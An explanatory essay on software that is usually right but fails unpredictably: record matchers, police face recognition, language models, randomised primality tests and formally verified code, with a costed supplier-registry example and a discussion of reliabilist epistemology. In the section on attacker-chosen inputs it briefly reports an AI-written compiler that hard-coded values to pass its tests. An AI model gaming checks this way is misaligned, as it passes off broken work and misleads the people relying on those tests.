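# Systems that are right most of the time: when to use a tool whose errors cannot be predicted

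## What it means for a tool to be right most of the time

Many computer systems accept almost any input and return a correct answer in most cases, but give no reliable sign of which answers are wrong. Examples include programs that link customer records across two databases, face recognition software, and the language models behind ChatGPT and similar assistants. Someone who tests such a system can usually say how often it is right. For example, Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results, are right about nine times in ten. Predicting which answers will be wrong is much harder, and people who have to work with these tools disagree about what to conclude from that.

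### Matchers

A matcher is a system that takes an input and returns the record, label, person or answer it calculates to correspond to that input. The simplest example is record linkage, where two databases describe the same people or companies but share no identifier, so a program has to work out from names and addresses which entries belong together. Spelling alone is a poor guide, because "Patricia" is spelled more like "Patrick" than "Trish", though Patricia and Trish may well be the same woman. Linkage programs score pairs of entries by how similar they are in spelling, meaning or both, and return the pairs with the best scores.

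Face and fingerprint systems do much the same with images. British police forces and other agencies run about 25,000 face searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the software. An officer submits a picture from a security camera or a phone, and the software scores it against the stored photographs and lists the closest ones for trained staff to review. Fingerprint software similarly ranks stored prints against a mark from a crime scene.

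A language model also fits the definition, although it has no list of stored answers to search. It generates text that, given its training, is a likely reply to a question. In *Building AI products*, Evans writes that these models "are not databases" and that an answer may be right without anyone being able to guarantee it.

### Exact methods, randomised algorithms and matchers

An exact method is a procedure guaranteed to be right on every input that meets its specification. For example, looking up a company by its registration number returns the right company if the number is valid and the registry is in order, and returns nothing if the number is missing. An exact method can still be useless for a job whose inputs don't meet its specification.

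A single run of a randomised algorithm is not certain to be right, but it comes with another kind of guarantee. The standard example is now called the Miller–Rabin test and comes from Rabin (1980), *Probabilistic Algorithm for Testing Primality*. It tests whether a large whole number n is prime. The program picks a random number b, the base, smaller than n, raises it to the power n − 1 and takes the remainder after division by n. If n is prime, this remainder is always 1, by a theorem of Fermat's. The program then checks whether smaller powers of b reveal a factor of n, using the exponents (n − 1)/2, (n − 1)/4 and so on as long as the exponent is whole. If the remainder is not 1 or a factor turns up, b is a "witness" and n is certainly composite, meaning a product of smaller numbers. If k bases in a row produce no witness, the program declares n prime, and only this verdict can be wrong.

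Rabin proved that for every composite number above 4, at least three quarters of the possible bases are witnesses. A single round therefore misses a composite number with probability at most 1/4, and k independent rounds all miss it with probability at most (1/4)^k. For example, 91 is 7 × 13, but it passes as prime with 18 of the 90 bases from 1 to 90. The other 72 are witnesses. The number passes with base 9 because 9³ = 729 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 91, and so do the higher powers of 9 used in the test. Five rounds miss 91 about once in 3,000 attempts, and with thirty rounds the bound for any composite number is below one in a billion billion.

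Some numbers are harder for the test than others. In Rabin's example, 652,969,351, only 75.13% of bases are witnesses, while the share is far higher for most composite numbers. But the theorem limits the error on the hard ones too, because it holds for each n separately. As Rabin writes, "no averaging over a range of n's is necessary".

Repetition helps here only because each round picks a new random base. A program that uses a fixed list of bases to save effort loses the guarantee. Davenport's *Primality Testing Revisited* cites a 29-digit composite number that passes as "probably prime" for every base on such a list. Running that program again on the number gives the same wrong answer, because it tests the same bases.

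A matcher is like the program with the fixed list in that its mistakes come mainly from the input. If a registry holds two firms with nearly the same name, a linkage program that picks the wrong one on the first run will pick it again on the tenth. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so its answers may vary between runs, but it tends to repeat mistakes that are common in its training data. Ten runs may therefore agree on the same wrong answer. No known theorem keeps the chance of error below a given figure for every name, face or question, partly because "the same company" and "the correct answer" have no formal definition against which to prove one.

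### Average and local error rates

A user can measure a matcher's accuracy. Larson (2024), in *Notes on how to use LLMs in your product*, describes the usual procedure for language models, which is to run the model on a set of prompts, record the responses and evaluate them. This estimates the model's accuracy on similar prompts, but not the accuracy of any one response, which Larson thinks a user cannot know.

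The average error rate is the share of wrong answers over all the inputs a tool receives. The local error rate, written e(x), is the share of wrong answers among inputs of one kind x. If p(x) is the share of inputs that are of kind x, then

average error rate = sum over all kinds x of p(x) · e(x).

Rabin's theorem guarantees that e(x) is at most (1/4)^k for every x, so the formula gives an average of at most (1/4)^k whatever the mix of inputs. A matcher can have a low average and still have a high e(x) for some kinds of input, if those kinds are rare in the test. Its average also changes when the mix does.

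Both effects show up in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), an evaluation of the face matcher that British police use on their national database. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among roughly 180,000 custody images. In 3,914 of the searches, the database held no picture of the person, so any match was false. With the threshold, the minimum similarity score for a match, set at 0.8, 2.7% of these searches produced a false match. The rate was 0.04% for White subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. The figure for Black subjects combines rates of 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women.

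| Threshold | Right person returned, all subjects | False match, all subjects | False match, White men | False match, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 1.6% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 8.4% | 71.6% |

The figures for single groups are based on few people (60 Black women took part, and the 9.9% figure has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points), but the laboratory found that the gap between Black women and Black men was far too large to be due to chance. With a stricter threshold, the gap shrinks but the system misses more people who are in the database.

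The laboratory also recalculated the results for other mixes of people. With equal numbers from each combination of ethnicity and gender, 34% of searches at threshold 0.7 returned a false match. With the mix of the national census the figure fell to 15%, and with the mix of police arrests to 13%. Only p(x) changed between these calculations, while the software, the threshold and every local rate stayed the same. The photographs were mostly of good quality, so these averages may well not describe the error rates for grainy pictures from security cameras.

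The Home Office has since bought a replacement algorithm, which it says can run at settings with no significant demographic variation. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that differences between demographic groups persist across the industry in the latest results from NIST, the US standards institute.

An error rate also depends on its denominator. Live face recognition compares passers-by with a watchlist and alerts officers to possible matches. According to POST, the UK Parliament's research office for science and technology, the Metropolitan Police received 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which ten, or about one in 200, were false. POST also gives a false positive rate of 0.0003%, which makes sense only if the same ten errors are divided by all the faces that passed the cameras. An officer about to stop someone because of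 an alert needs the one-in-200 rate, or a different rate if the person belongs to a group on which the software does badly. Choosing which past cases should supply the rate for a new one is an old difficulty in probability theory, called the reference class problem.

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, treats the gap between average and local error as an economic problem. Users care how reliable a tool is on the task in front of them, but they mostly observe its overall quality. Gans pictures the tool as a bridge whose pylons are the things it "knows". The planks sag between pylons, so long spans are dangerous. If spans of 2 metres alternate with spans of 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 20% of the way on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the span underfoot averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A walker who tolerates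 an average of up to 6 metres would accept the bridge based on the 5-metre figure, but ought to refuse it because the average underfoot is above that limit.

Doubling the number of pylons would cut the spans to 1 and 4 metres and make the whole bridge safer, but 80% of the walk would still be on the longer spans. Gans uses this to explain why models' failures keep surprising people even as test scores improve. The bridge is a deliberate simplification, and whether users encounter a tool's weak spots much more often than test scores suggest depends on what they ask of it. A test with too many hard questions would make the tool seem less reliable than it is in use.

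### Silent failure

This would matter little if users could always tell when the tool had failed, as they sometimes can. In the police test, the software could not extract the features it needed from one of the 3,513 photographs of people who were in the database, and it reported the failure. An operator who sees that message knows to try something else.

A silent failure is a wrong answer that looks the same as a right one. In the same test, when the person was in the database and the laboratory set no threshold, the software ranked the correct face first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, or 99.9%. When the person is not in the database, a search without a threshold still returns a list of the most similar faces, all of them wrong. An officer with a picture of an unknown suspect does not know whether the suspect is in the database, and so does not know which of these results to expect.

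In 2024, Evans asked ChatGPT about the online visa application for India and found most of the points in its answer partly or completely wrong. The errors were obvious only because Evans had just spent an hour struggling through the form. An applicant who asked ChatGPT first would have had no reason to doubt the answer. Language models have improved a great deal since then, but their wrong answers still tend to be as fluent as their right ones.

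The harm from an undetected error depends on how people use the result. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes a Tennessee grandmother who spent nearly six months in jail because of a false face match. It also describes a shop chain whose staff confronted customers, and searched an 11-year-old girl, because of bad matches. British police treat the results of searches on their national database as intelligence, and the Home Office says that both a trained operator and an investigating officer must review every possible match before anyone acts on it. The time this review takes has to be weighed against the harm from undetected errors.

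### The registry example

The following example, including its numbers, is invented to compare costs. A company wants to match each of 10,000 supplier names to an entry in the official company registry.

A matcher returns one registry entry for each name in a list of 10,000. It gets 1% of the 9,000 easy names wrong, which is 90 errors, and 41% of the 1,000 hard names wrong, which is 410. The total is 500 errors, an average error rate of 5%. The hard names are a tenth of the list but account for 82% of the errors.

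The user cannot tell from the list which names will be hard to match. The difficulty of matching "Harlow Tools" depends less on the name itself than on how many companies in the registry share it and whether the supplier trades under a name it never registered. The user can, however, draw a random sample, match it by hand and count the matcher's mistakes. The error rate in a large enough sample will be close to 5%.

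In this example, we assume that a clerk takes 5 minutes to match a name by hand and is always right. Checking an answer from the matcher takes 1 minute. If nobody catches an error, a payment goes to the wrong firm, and sorting that out later takes 30 minutes.

Leaving the matcher's answers unchecked saves time on average, but not for hard names. Across all names, an unchecked answer loses an expected 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 minutes, while the clerk takes 5 minutes. The expected loss is only 0.3 minutes for an easy name, but for a hard name it is 0.41 × 30 = 12.3 minutes, more than twice the clerk's time.

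A second matcher that errs on 5% of the easy names and 5% of the hard ones would also make 500 errors, so a test that reports only the average would give both tools the same score. With the second matcher, every name carries the same risk of error, so knowing which names are hard would not help. If half the names on next year's list were hard, the first matcher's error rate would rise to 21%, while the second's would stay at 5%.

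A user who knows the first matcher's 5% error rate, but not which names are hard, has several options, each with serious defenders. The user might use an exact method wherever one applies, or accept the error rate and use the answers as they are. A more cautious user might keep only the high-confidence answers, or spend the extra minute to check them. Others might tolerate the errors because the same tool can also do many other jobs.

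## The case for exact methods

People who prefer exact methods would settle as many supplier names as possible with a lookup and use the matcher only for the rest. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Edsger Dijkstra (1970) gave the basic reason for wanting a guarantee, using the example of a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit whole numbers. Trying all 2^54 possible pairs would take the circuit more than 10,000 years, so it will multiply almost none of them in its lifetime. Its users still need it to be right on every pair, because they don't know in advance which few will come up. Testing a sample can't establish that, since the sample may miss whole classes of difficult pairs. Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal faults but never show that there are none, and that a convincing case for correctness has to draw on how the circuit or program works inside.

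Dijkstra returned to the subject in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, a short note from the late 1970s against proposals to instruct computers in everyday language. He considered formal notation a privilege, not the burden many people found it, because a few simple rules are enough to exclude a great deal of nonsense. With better programming languages, many slips already produced an error message instead of a wrong answer. In everyday language it is easy to make "statements the nonsense of which is not obvious". Dijkstra was wrong to predict that programming in everyday language would fail, as language models have since shown, but his complaint about unnoticed mistakes applies to them too.

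### Guarantees combine and errors multiply

Suppose one program reads the registration number from any form in a standard layout, and a second finds the right company for any registration number. If engineers have proved both claims, running one program after the other finds the right company for every such form. Adding more proven steps doesn't make the result less reliable. Leonardo de Moura, chief architect of Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, emphasizes this advantage in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). De Moura argues that engineers can verify each part separately and rely on the whole, while parts that pass their own tests may still fail together.

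A chain of fallible steps becomes less reliable as it gets longer. If the steps are independent and each is right with probability p, all n steps are right with probability p^n. Dijkstra used this formula for large programs built from many parts. A tool that is right 95% of the time on each step completes ten steps without error 60% of the time, and twenty steps 36% of the time. It would have to be right 99.5% of the time on each step to complete ten steps without error 95% of the time.

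| Accuracy per step | All 10 steps right | All 20 steps right | All 100 steps right | Steps at which success falls below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 90% | 693 |

*Gears and Ghosts* (2026), an essay comparing conventional software with language models, concludes that people can stack conventional programs in as many layers as an operating system has, but can't do the same with language models.

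The formula is only a rough guide to what language models do. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) note in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that it assumes constant accuracy and no chance to correct a mistake. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them to keep a running total as words came in. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 steps without a mistake. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier steps, the models made more mistakes afterwards. This did not happen with models that reason at length before answering.

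Tests on more realistic tasks also depart from the formula. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), one model completed 75.8% of short tasks. By the formula, it should have completed about 33% of tasks four times as long, but it completed 22%. Across the ten models in the study, however, average success was no lower on very long tasks (52%) than on long ones (51%). *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". In one test it describes, models ran a simulated vending machine business. The capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong, and the models rarely recovered.

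Voting can make a chain of fallible steps very reliable if, at each step, the right answer turns up more often than any particular wrong one. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved a 20-disk puzzle in over a million steps without a mistake. The system asked language models for each move several times and accepted a move once it had enough votes. Voting would not help with a supplier name for which the matcher returns the same wrong company every time.

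In a forum discussion of de Moura's essay, opened by the user regulator, one programmer objected that two components can each be proven correct and still cause a failure together. Suppose that one program resends a payment instruction until it receives a confirmation, and another carries out every instruction it receives. If a confirmation gets lost, the company pays twice. Both programs meet their specifications, but nobody specified that the company should pay each invoice only once. De Moura's claim about combining guarantees holds for properties that the shared specification includes.

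### Repairing a fault once

When a conventional program gives a wrong answer, a programmer can trace the calculation back to the faulty line and correct it. For example, if lookups fail because a spreadsheet removed the leading zeros from some registration numbers, one change to the program fixes every affected lookup. A language model has no single line that produces a given wrong answer. Its developers can train it on more examples, but they can't be sure that the mistake won't come back when someone words the question differently, or that the training hasn't caused new mistakes.

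*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Cynthia Rudin, 2018) makes a similar argument for interpretable models, whose workings a person can follow. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records, some from the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained much more by studying what the models did, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. After several rounds of corrections, the most accurate models were also simple.

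This was one project, and people sometimes find such faults in opaque models too. Rudin cites researchers who noticed that their neural network for reading X-rays was relying on the word "portable" in the image, which described the equipment, not the patient. But a fault that nobody has thought to look for is easier to find in a simple model.

### Answering for a rule

US courts have used a program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs, and its maker keeps the formula secret. Rudin compares it with a rule that has only three conditions. The rule predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County in Florida, COMPAS and the rule had similar error rates.

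A defendant can dispute the short rule, and a judge can see what it leaves out. COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A company that sells a secret formula also has little reason to be careful, because it profits from the formula while defendants bear the consequences of wrong predictions. Rudin therefore proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model if an interpretable one performs as well. A weaker proposal would only require organisations to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

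The short rule is wrong about as often as COMPAS, so it isn't an exact method for predicting arrests. Its advantage is that someone can state and defend it. Rudin also thinks COMPAS would be interpretable if its maker published it, so the obstacle is a trade secret, not the model's complexity. Similarly, De Moura argues that formal specifications let others examine the decision about what counts as "correct" for a voting system or a medical device, though they don't settle who should make that decision.

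### Inputs chosen by an attacker

A tool's average error rate is of little use if someone is trying to make the tool fail. An attacker who finds a kind of input x that a matcher handles badly can send only inputs of that kind, and the error rate is then e(x), however low the average. For example, a fraudster could register a company with almost the same name as a real supplier and hope that the matcher directs the supplier's payments to it. The similar name would not affect a lookup by registration number.

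De Moura argues that a program can be built to pass any fixed set of tests, and cites an AI-written compiler with values hard-coded to satisfy its tests. A proof covers every input, so it leaves no exceptions for an attacker to find. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* calls proving a system correct "the last patch you need", but says that proofs are extremely hard to construct, even for experts.

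AI agents rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than about a gigabyte returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes one programmer's attempt to break the result by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of odd inputs. More than 105 million runs turned up no memory faults in the verified code, but they exposed two bugs elsewhere. One was in the unverified code that opens archive files, which crashed on a 156-byte file labelled as enormous. The other was in the supporting code that every Lean program relies on. Similarly, the post notes that testers in 2011 found bugs in the unverified front end of CompCert, a C compiler, but none in its verified optimisation passes.

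The program that checks the proofs can have bugs too. According to the July 2026 release notes of Lean (2026), a malicious program could trick Lean's checker into accepting a proof of any statement, even a false one. A second checker didn't share the bug, but it had a different one, and an attacker could have exploited both at once. The developers fixed Lean's bug in a new release. When a system has been proved correct, an attacker therefore has to look for errors in what the proof takes for granted, including the checker.

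### Exactness relative to a specification

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but the specification may be wrong or incomplete. The zlib theorem, for instance, would also be true of a pair of programs that copied the data without compressing it.

Such gaps occur in practice. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) examined a cryptographic library after its maker, Cryspen, said that nobody had found bugs in the verified code. It reports two bugs in the mathematical specification and one in a proof that the documentation described as complete. The blog Proofs and Intuitions (2026) reports that 10% of the specifications in leading tests of verified code generation were so weak that a program could satisfy them without doing its job.

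An exact method also depends on correct inputs. Rudin notes that if people mistype 1% of the entries for COMPAS, more than half of the completed forms will contain a mistake. For a form with 130 entries and independent mistakes, the share is 73% (1 − 0.99^130). The program will calculate a score from a mistyped form without warning. In *LLMs are a 400-year-long confidence trick*, Renner argues that after centuries of using calculators, people treat a machine's answer as the gold standard, which makes such errors harder to catch.

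### The registry rule and the leftover names

In the registry example, the exact method is a rule that joins a supplier to a company if their registration numbers are identical. The rule takes 40 hours, or 2,400 minutes, to build. Its scope is 60%, so it handles 6,000 of the 10,000 names, and it makes no errors on them. The clerk matches the other 4,000 by hand at 5 minutes each, which takes 20,000 minutes. The total is 22,400 minutes, compared with 50,000 if the clerk matches every name. The rule has saved as much time as it took to build once it has handled 480 names.

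These figures assume that every registration number on the list is correct. If a supplier has entered its parent company's number, the rule returns the parent company and gives no sign of a problem. If 1% of the 6,000 numbers were wrong in this way, the 60 errors would take 1,800 minutes to sort out.

The leftover names account for almost nine tenths of the exact method's time. They are also why it takes longer here than the expected 15,000 minutes lost by accepting all the matcher's answers unchecked.

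One answer from defenders of exact methods is to change the task so that fewer cases are left over. Dijkstra's 1972 lecture *The Humble Programmer* urged programmers to write only programs they could fully understand, and argued that such programs were enough for any problem an algorithm can solve. Similarly, the company could ask its suppliers for their registration numbers. If half of the remaining 4,000 replied with a correct number, the total would fall to 12,400 minutes plus the time spent asking. Leaving that time aside, the exact route becomes faster than the unchecked matcher once fewer than 2,520 names are left for the clerk.

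Another answer is that exact methods are getting cheaper. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system. Proving its 8,700 lines of code correct took 20 person-years, or about half a day per line. For most software, bugs cost less than such a proof would. Kleppmann expects AI to write these proofs cheaply, since a checker can reject invalid ones, and thinks the hard part will then be writing the right specification. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark goes further, suggesting that AI systems could turn part of what they have learned into ordinary code, with a proof that it meets a human-written specification.

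This would help with jobs that someone can specify, but nobody has fully specified when two names belong to the same company. *Gears and Ghosts* warns that merging two customer spreadsheets with conventional code leads to endless special cases, which also troubled the rule-based expert systems of the 1980s. Rudin argues for putting in the work anyway, because in a high-stakes decision an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model. That argument is persuasive for prison sentences, but less so for a misdirected payment that takes half an hour to sort out.

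*Gears and Ghosts* recommends using conventional code for everything it can do and a language model only for the rest. How well this works for the supplier list depends on which names the rule covers. If the hard names are spread evenly, the matcher makes 200 errors on the 4,000 leftovers, and the total time, including building the rule, is 8,400 minutes. But suppliers with tidy records may well be the ones that are easy to match. If all 1,000 hard names are among the leftovers, the matcher makes 440 errors (11%), and the total is 15,600 minutes. The rule would then have prevented only 60 errors, saving less time than the 40 hours it took to build.

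## The case for trusting a track record

Nobody has an exact rule for the supplier names without registration numbers, but the matcher is right about most of them. People often rely on a tool just because it is usually right. Most drivers trust a fuel gauge without knowing how it works, because it has seldom been wrong. Under one theory in epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge, a good track record can be enough reason to trust a tool.

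### Process reliabilism

Goldman (1979) observed in *What Is Justified Belief?* that wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation often lead to error, while perception, memory and sound reasoning mostly lead to the truth. He concluded that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. Philosophers call this theory process reliabilism.

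The process that produces a justified belief doesn't have to be perfect, so the belief can turn out to be false. Justification also comes in degrees. Someone who sees a mountain goat from 30 yards away has a better justified belief than someone who glimpses it in the distance, because beliefs based on distant glimpses are wrong more often.

A belief can be justified even if the person who holds it doesn't know why it is. Goldman's example is someone who learned a fact from good evidence and has since forgotten the evidence. The belief is still justified, although the person could no longer defend it. By the same reasoning, a clerk could be justified in believing the matcher's answer without knowing how the matcher works.

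Goldman required processes that start from other beliefs, such as reasoning, to be only "conditionally reliable", or mostly right when those beliefs are true, because good reasoning from false premises may well lead to a false conclusion. A lookup by registration number is reliable in this sense, since it finds the right company if the number is correct. The matcher sometimes fails even when the supplier's name is correct, so we have to judge its reliability by its record.

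### Opaque software

*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) applies reliabilism to computer simulations. A simulation carries out far more steps than a person could follow, which philosophers call epistemic opacity. If researchers had to check every step before believing a result, they could believe almost none. Durán and Formanek argue that researchers are justified in believing the results if the simulation is a reliable process. They call this view computational reliabilism. In an example they borrow from Goldman, a good espresso from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next one will be good, while a lucky cup from a bad machine does not.

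They accept four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements.
- Robustness analysis, which checks whether models built in different ways give the same result.
- The history of the techniques used, including their failures.
- Expert knowledge, which they consider weak on its own because experts can be idiosyncratic.

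Two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy illustrate robustness. One followed individual people and the other whole groups. They agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the group simulation predicted that 5–10% more of the population would be infected, because it modelled people within a group as mixing evenly. Such agreement is good evidence only if the models differ in the right ways. Two matchers trained on the same data may agree because they make the same mistakes.

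*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the view to machine learning and sorts the indicators of reliability into three types: technical performance, such as accuracy and error handling; a basis in scientific knowledge; and scrutiny by other researchers and the public. Scrutiny played a part after a program called BenevolentAI suggested the arthritis drug baricitinib for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug could leave some patients vulnerable to other viruses, and the team accepted limits on when to rely on the suggestion.

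For Durán, reliability is a tendency to be right that would continue in similar cases, and "not merely a matter of track record". The main example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. On about 1,850 identity photographs, it achieved 0.954 on a standard measure of accuracy, which means that if we pick one photograph from each group at random, the network gives the criminal's the higher score about 95% of the time. Durán takes this, somewhat loosely, to mean that it classified about 95% of the faces correctly. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, about the same as guessing, so the original result was not just a product of overfitting.

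Durán still denies that this network's output would justify calling anyone a criminal. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network uses only facial features. Someone who trusts track records could reach the same conclusion for a different reason, because the test photographs were far from a random sample of the public. Suppose the network were right about 95% of criminals and 95% of everyone else, and 1 person in 100 were a criminal. Among 10,000 people, it would flag 95 criminals and 495 others.

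The demand that a tool be based on scientific theory is less persuasive for supplier names. A clerk can find out which company a supplier name refers to, so the matcher's record measures what its users want to know. But even an accurate record can mislead people about how to use a tool. Durán describes a neural network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk. The rating was statistically accurate, but it reflected the care those patients had received, while doctors expected a prediction that assumed the same care for everyone. A hospital that gave asthma patients less care because of their low scores would remove one of the reasons the scores were low.

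A record from one place may not hold in another. Durán says that IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, did well in the United States, but adds that journalists found many of IBM's claims exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its answers agreed with those of local doctors. Durán concludes that some algorithms may be only "locally reliable", which raises the question of how similar two places must be for a record from one to apply in the other.

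### The generality problem

In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998), Conee and Feldman argue that reliabilists can't answer this question. In their example, Smith looks out of a window, sees a maple tree and believes that there is a maple near the house. The process that formed this belief can be described as sight, as judging a tree from the shape of its leaves, or as identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction (the window pane). Sight is fairly reliable, and judging by leaf shape may be more so, but people are generally bad at identifying trees behind solid obstructions. Goldman's theory requires "the process" to be reliable but doesn't specify which description to use. Conee and Feldman compare this to explaining that the "suitable type" of horse wins races without saying what makes a horse suitable.

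Goldman had already noticed the difficulty. If we describe a process so narrowly that it happens only once, it is either completely reliable or completely unreliable, depending on whether the one belief it produced was true.

Conee and Feldman call the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak". They require a solution to follow a general principle instead of picking a description case by case, to give plausible verdicts, and to explain justification by reliability rather than by another standard, such as the quality of the person's evidence. They find that everyday categories are too broad, since a hasty glance is enough to know that there is a tree in the garden but not how many leaves it has. Grouping beliefs by subject doesn't work either, because most people can recognise a giraffe but easily mistake a crocodile for an alligator. Scientific categories don't settle which description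 to use, since the same act of seeing is an electrochemical, a perceptual and a visual process.

*Epistemic Agency and the Generality Problem* proposes that the relevant process depends on how the person arrived at their degree of confidence. But philosophers still don't agree that any of the proposed solutions works, according to a summary of the debate on PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers.

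The reference class problem in probability theory is similar. In the registry example, "Harlow Tools" is one of the 10,000 supplier names, which have an overall error rate of 5%. If it is also a hard name, it belongs to a class with an error rate of 41%. It belongs to countless other classes too, such as two-word names, names of toolmakers and names the company added in March. Each class has its own error rate, and none is the single correct rate for Harlow Tools. If we narrow the class to this one name, the rate is either 0% or 100%, and we can't tell which without knowing the right answer.

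A common rule of thumb is to use the narrowest class with enough data, but this doesn't always identify a single class. Suppose the matcher does well on Scottish suppliers and badly on toolmakers, and Harlow Tools is the only Scottish toolmaker on the list. Both classes have enough data, but their track records support opposite conclusions about whether to trust the matcher on Harlow Tools, and the class of Scottish toolmakers contains only that one name. A theorem also limits what data can establish, without further assumptions, about the chance of error on a single input.

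A company can often act without deciding which class a name belongs in. If matching a name by hand takes a clerk 5 minutes and an undetected error wastes 30, matching by hand is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 5/30, or about 17%. If every plausible class for a name has an error rate between 2% and 8%, the company can accept the tool's answer whichever class it uses. The choice matters for Harlow Tools because one class gives an error rate of 5%, which is below 17%, and another gives 41%, which is above it.

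### Error rates in face recognition

Face recognition shows how much the choice of class can matter. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) reports a test by the US institute NIST in which an algorithm compared photographs of different men aged 20 to 35, always with the same threshold. When both men were born in Poland, it wrongly matched them in 1 of 24,000 comparisons. When both were born in Ghana, the rate was 1 in 1,550, about 15 times as high. When one was born in each country, the rate was only about 1 in a million.

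The chance of a false match therefore depends on both people. Suppose a border officer wants to know how likely the software is to let an impostor through on a Ghanaian man's passport. The rate is very low if the impostor could be anyone in the world. But someone who wants to use a stolen passport has good reason to choose one whose photo looks like him, so the rate for men from the same country is more relevant, and even that may underestimate the risk.

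The differences can be larger when software searches a whole database. In one NIST test, software searched for people who were not in the database, using a threshold meant to allow a false match in 1 search out of 500. Grother reports false match rates of 1 in 16 for East Asian women and about 1 in 1,300 for East European men.

According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, the risk of a false match varies between groups even when the photographs are excellent, possibly because the algorithm's training data included too few people from some groups. Failures to match two photographs of the same person depend much more on picture quality. For example, poor lighting can obscure dark-skinned faces, too much light can wash out fair-skinned ones, and a camera at the wrong height shows very tall or short people at an angle.

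Grother calls the conditions in which software works well a "capture envelope", which includes the pose, lighting, sharpness and resolution of the picture. Outside the envelope, the software can miss more true matches and also make more false ones, as happens when a face turns away from the camera. A picture of only 32 by 24 pixels can get a high similarity score with a photograph of somebody else.

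Accuracy also depends on age, and recognition works best for people between 30 and 60. One algorithm from 2024 searched 1.6 million photographs for people whose stored picture was taken ten years earlier, when they were young teenagers. It missed 15.5% of the women and 22.3% of the men. Ageing reduces accuracy much more for some algorithms than for others.

The relevant record also depends on the version of the software. Grother compared two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, but one from 2024 and one from 2025 found a strong match. A police force that still uses an old algorithm can't rely on the record of a new one.

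Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, include error rates for separate groups among the indicators of reliability. They also want organisations to keep monitoring a system after introducing it and to tell users when it changes. But they acknowledge that such figures summarise past cases and don't establish whether a user should rely on the system in the next one. The user has to decide without knowing the right answer, since otherwise they wouldn't need the system.

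### Bootstrapping

The philosopher Jonathan Vogel raised another objection, about how anyone finds out that a process is reliable. In his example, a driver who has never checked whether the fuel gauge works sees that it reads "full" and concludes that the tank is full. The driver then reasons that the gauge was right this time. After doing this every day for a month, the driver has a record of thirty correct readings and concludes that the gauge is reliable.

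This is a bad argument, because a broken gauge would have produced the same perfect record. But process reliabilism seems to allow it. If the gauge is in fact reliable, the driver's beliefs about the tank are justified, and so are the driver's beliefs about what the gauge reads, since eyesight is reliable too. The driver apparently gains a justified belief that the gauge works without testing it.

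Organisations can make the same mistake with a matcher. A company might count every answer as correct unless someone complains, or ask a language model to grade its own answers. It might also treat agreement between two runs as evidence of accuracy, although the matcher tends to repeat its mistakes.

Durán and Formanek respond by adding a requirement to Goldman's theory. Researchers who use a method to show that a simulation is reliable must also have reasons to think the method is reliable. For example, a simulation that needs random starting positions can't be trusted if its random number generator produces a pattern, however carefully someone has checked the rest. The requirement rules out the driver's argument, but it creates a chain in which each method needs support from another. Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where the chain ends.

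In practice, an independent check is usually enough. A clerk who phones a supplier for its registration number gets evidence that doesn't depend on the matcher. The clerk should do this before seeing the matcher's answer, because someone who has seen a plausible answer may accept it, and the audit will then miss errors.

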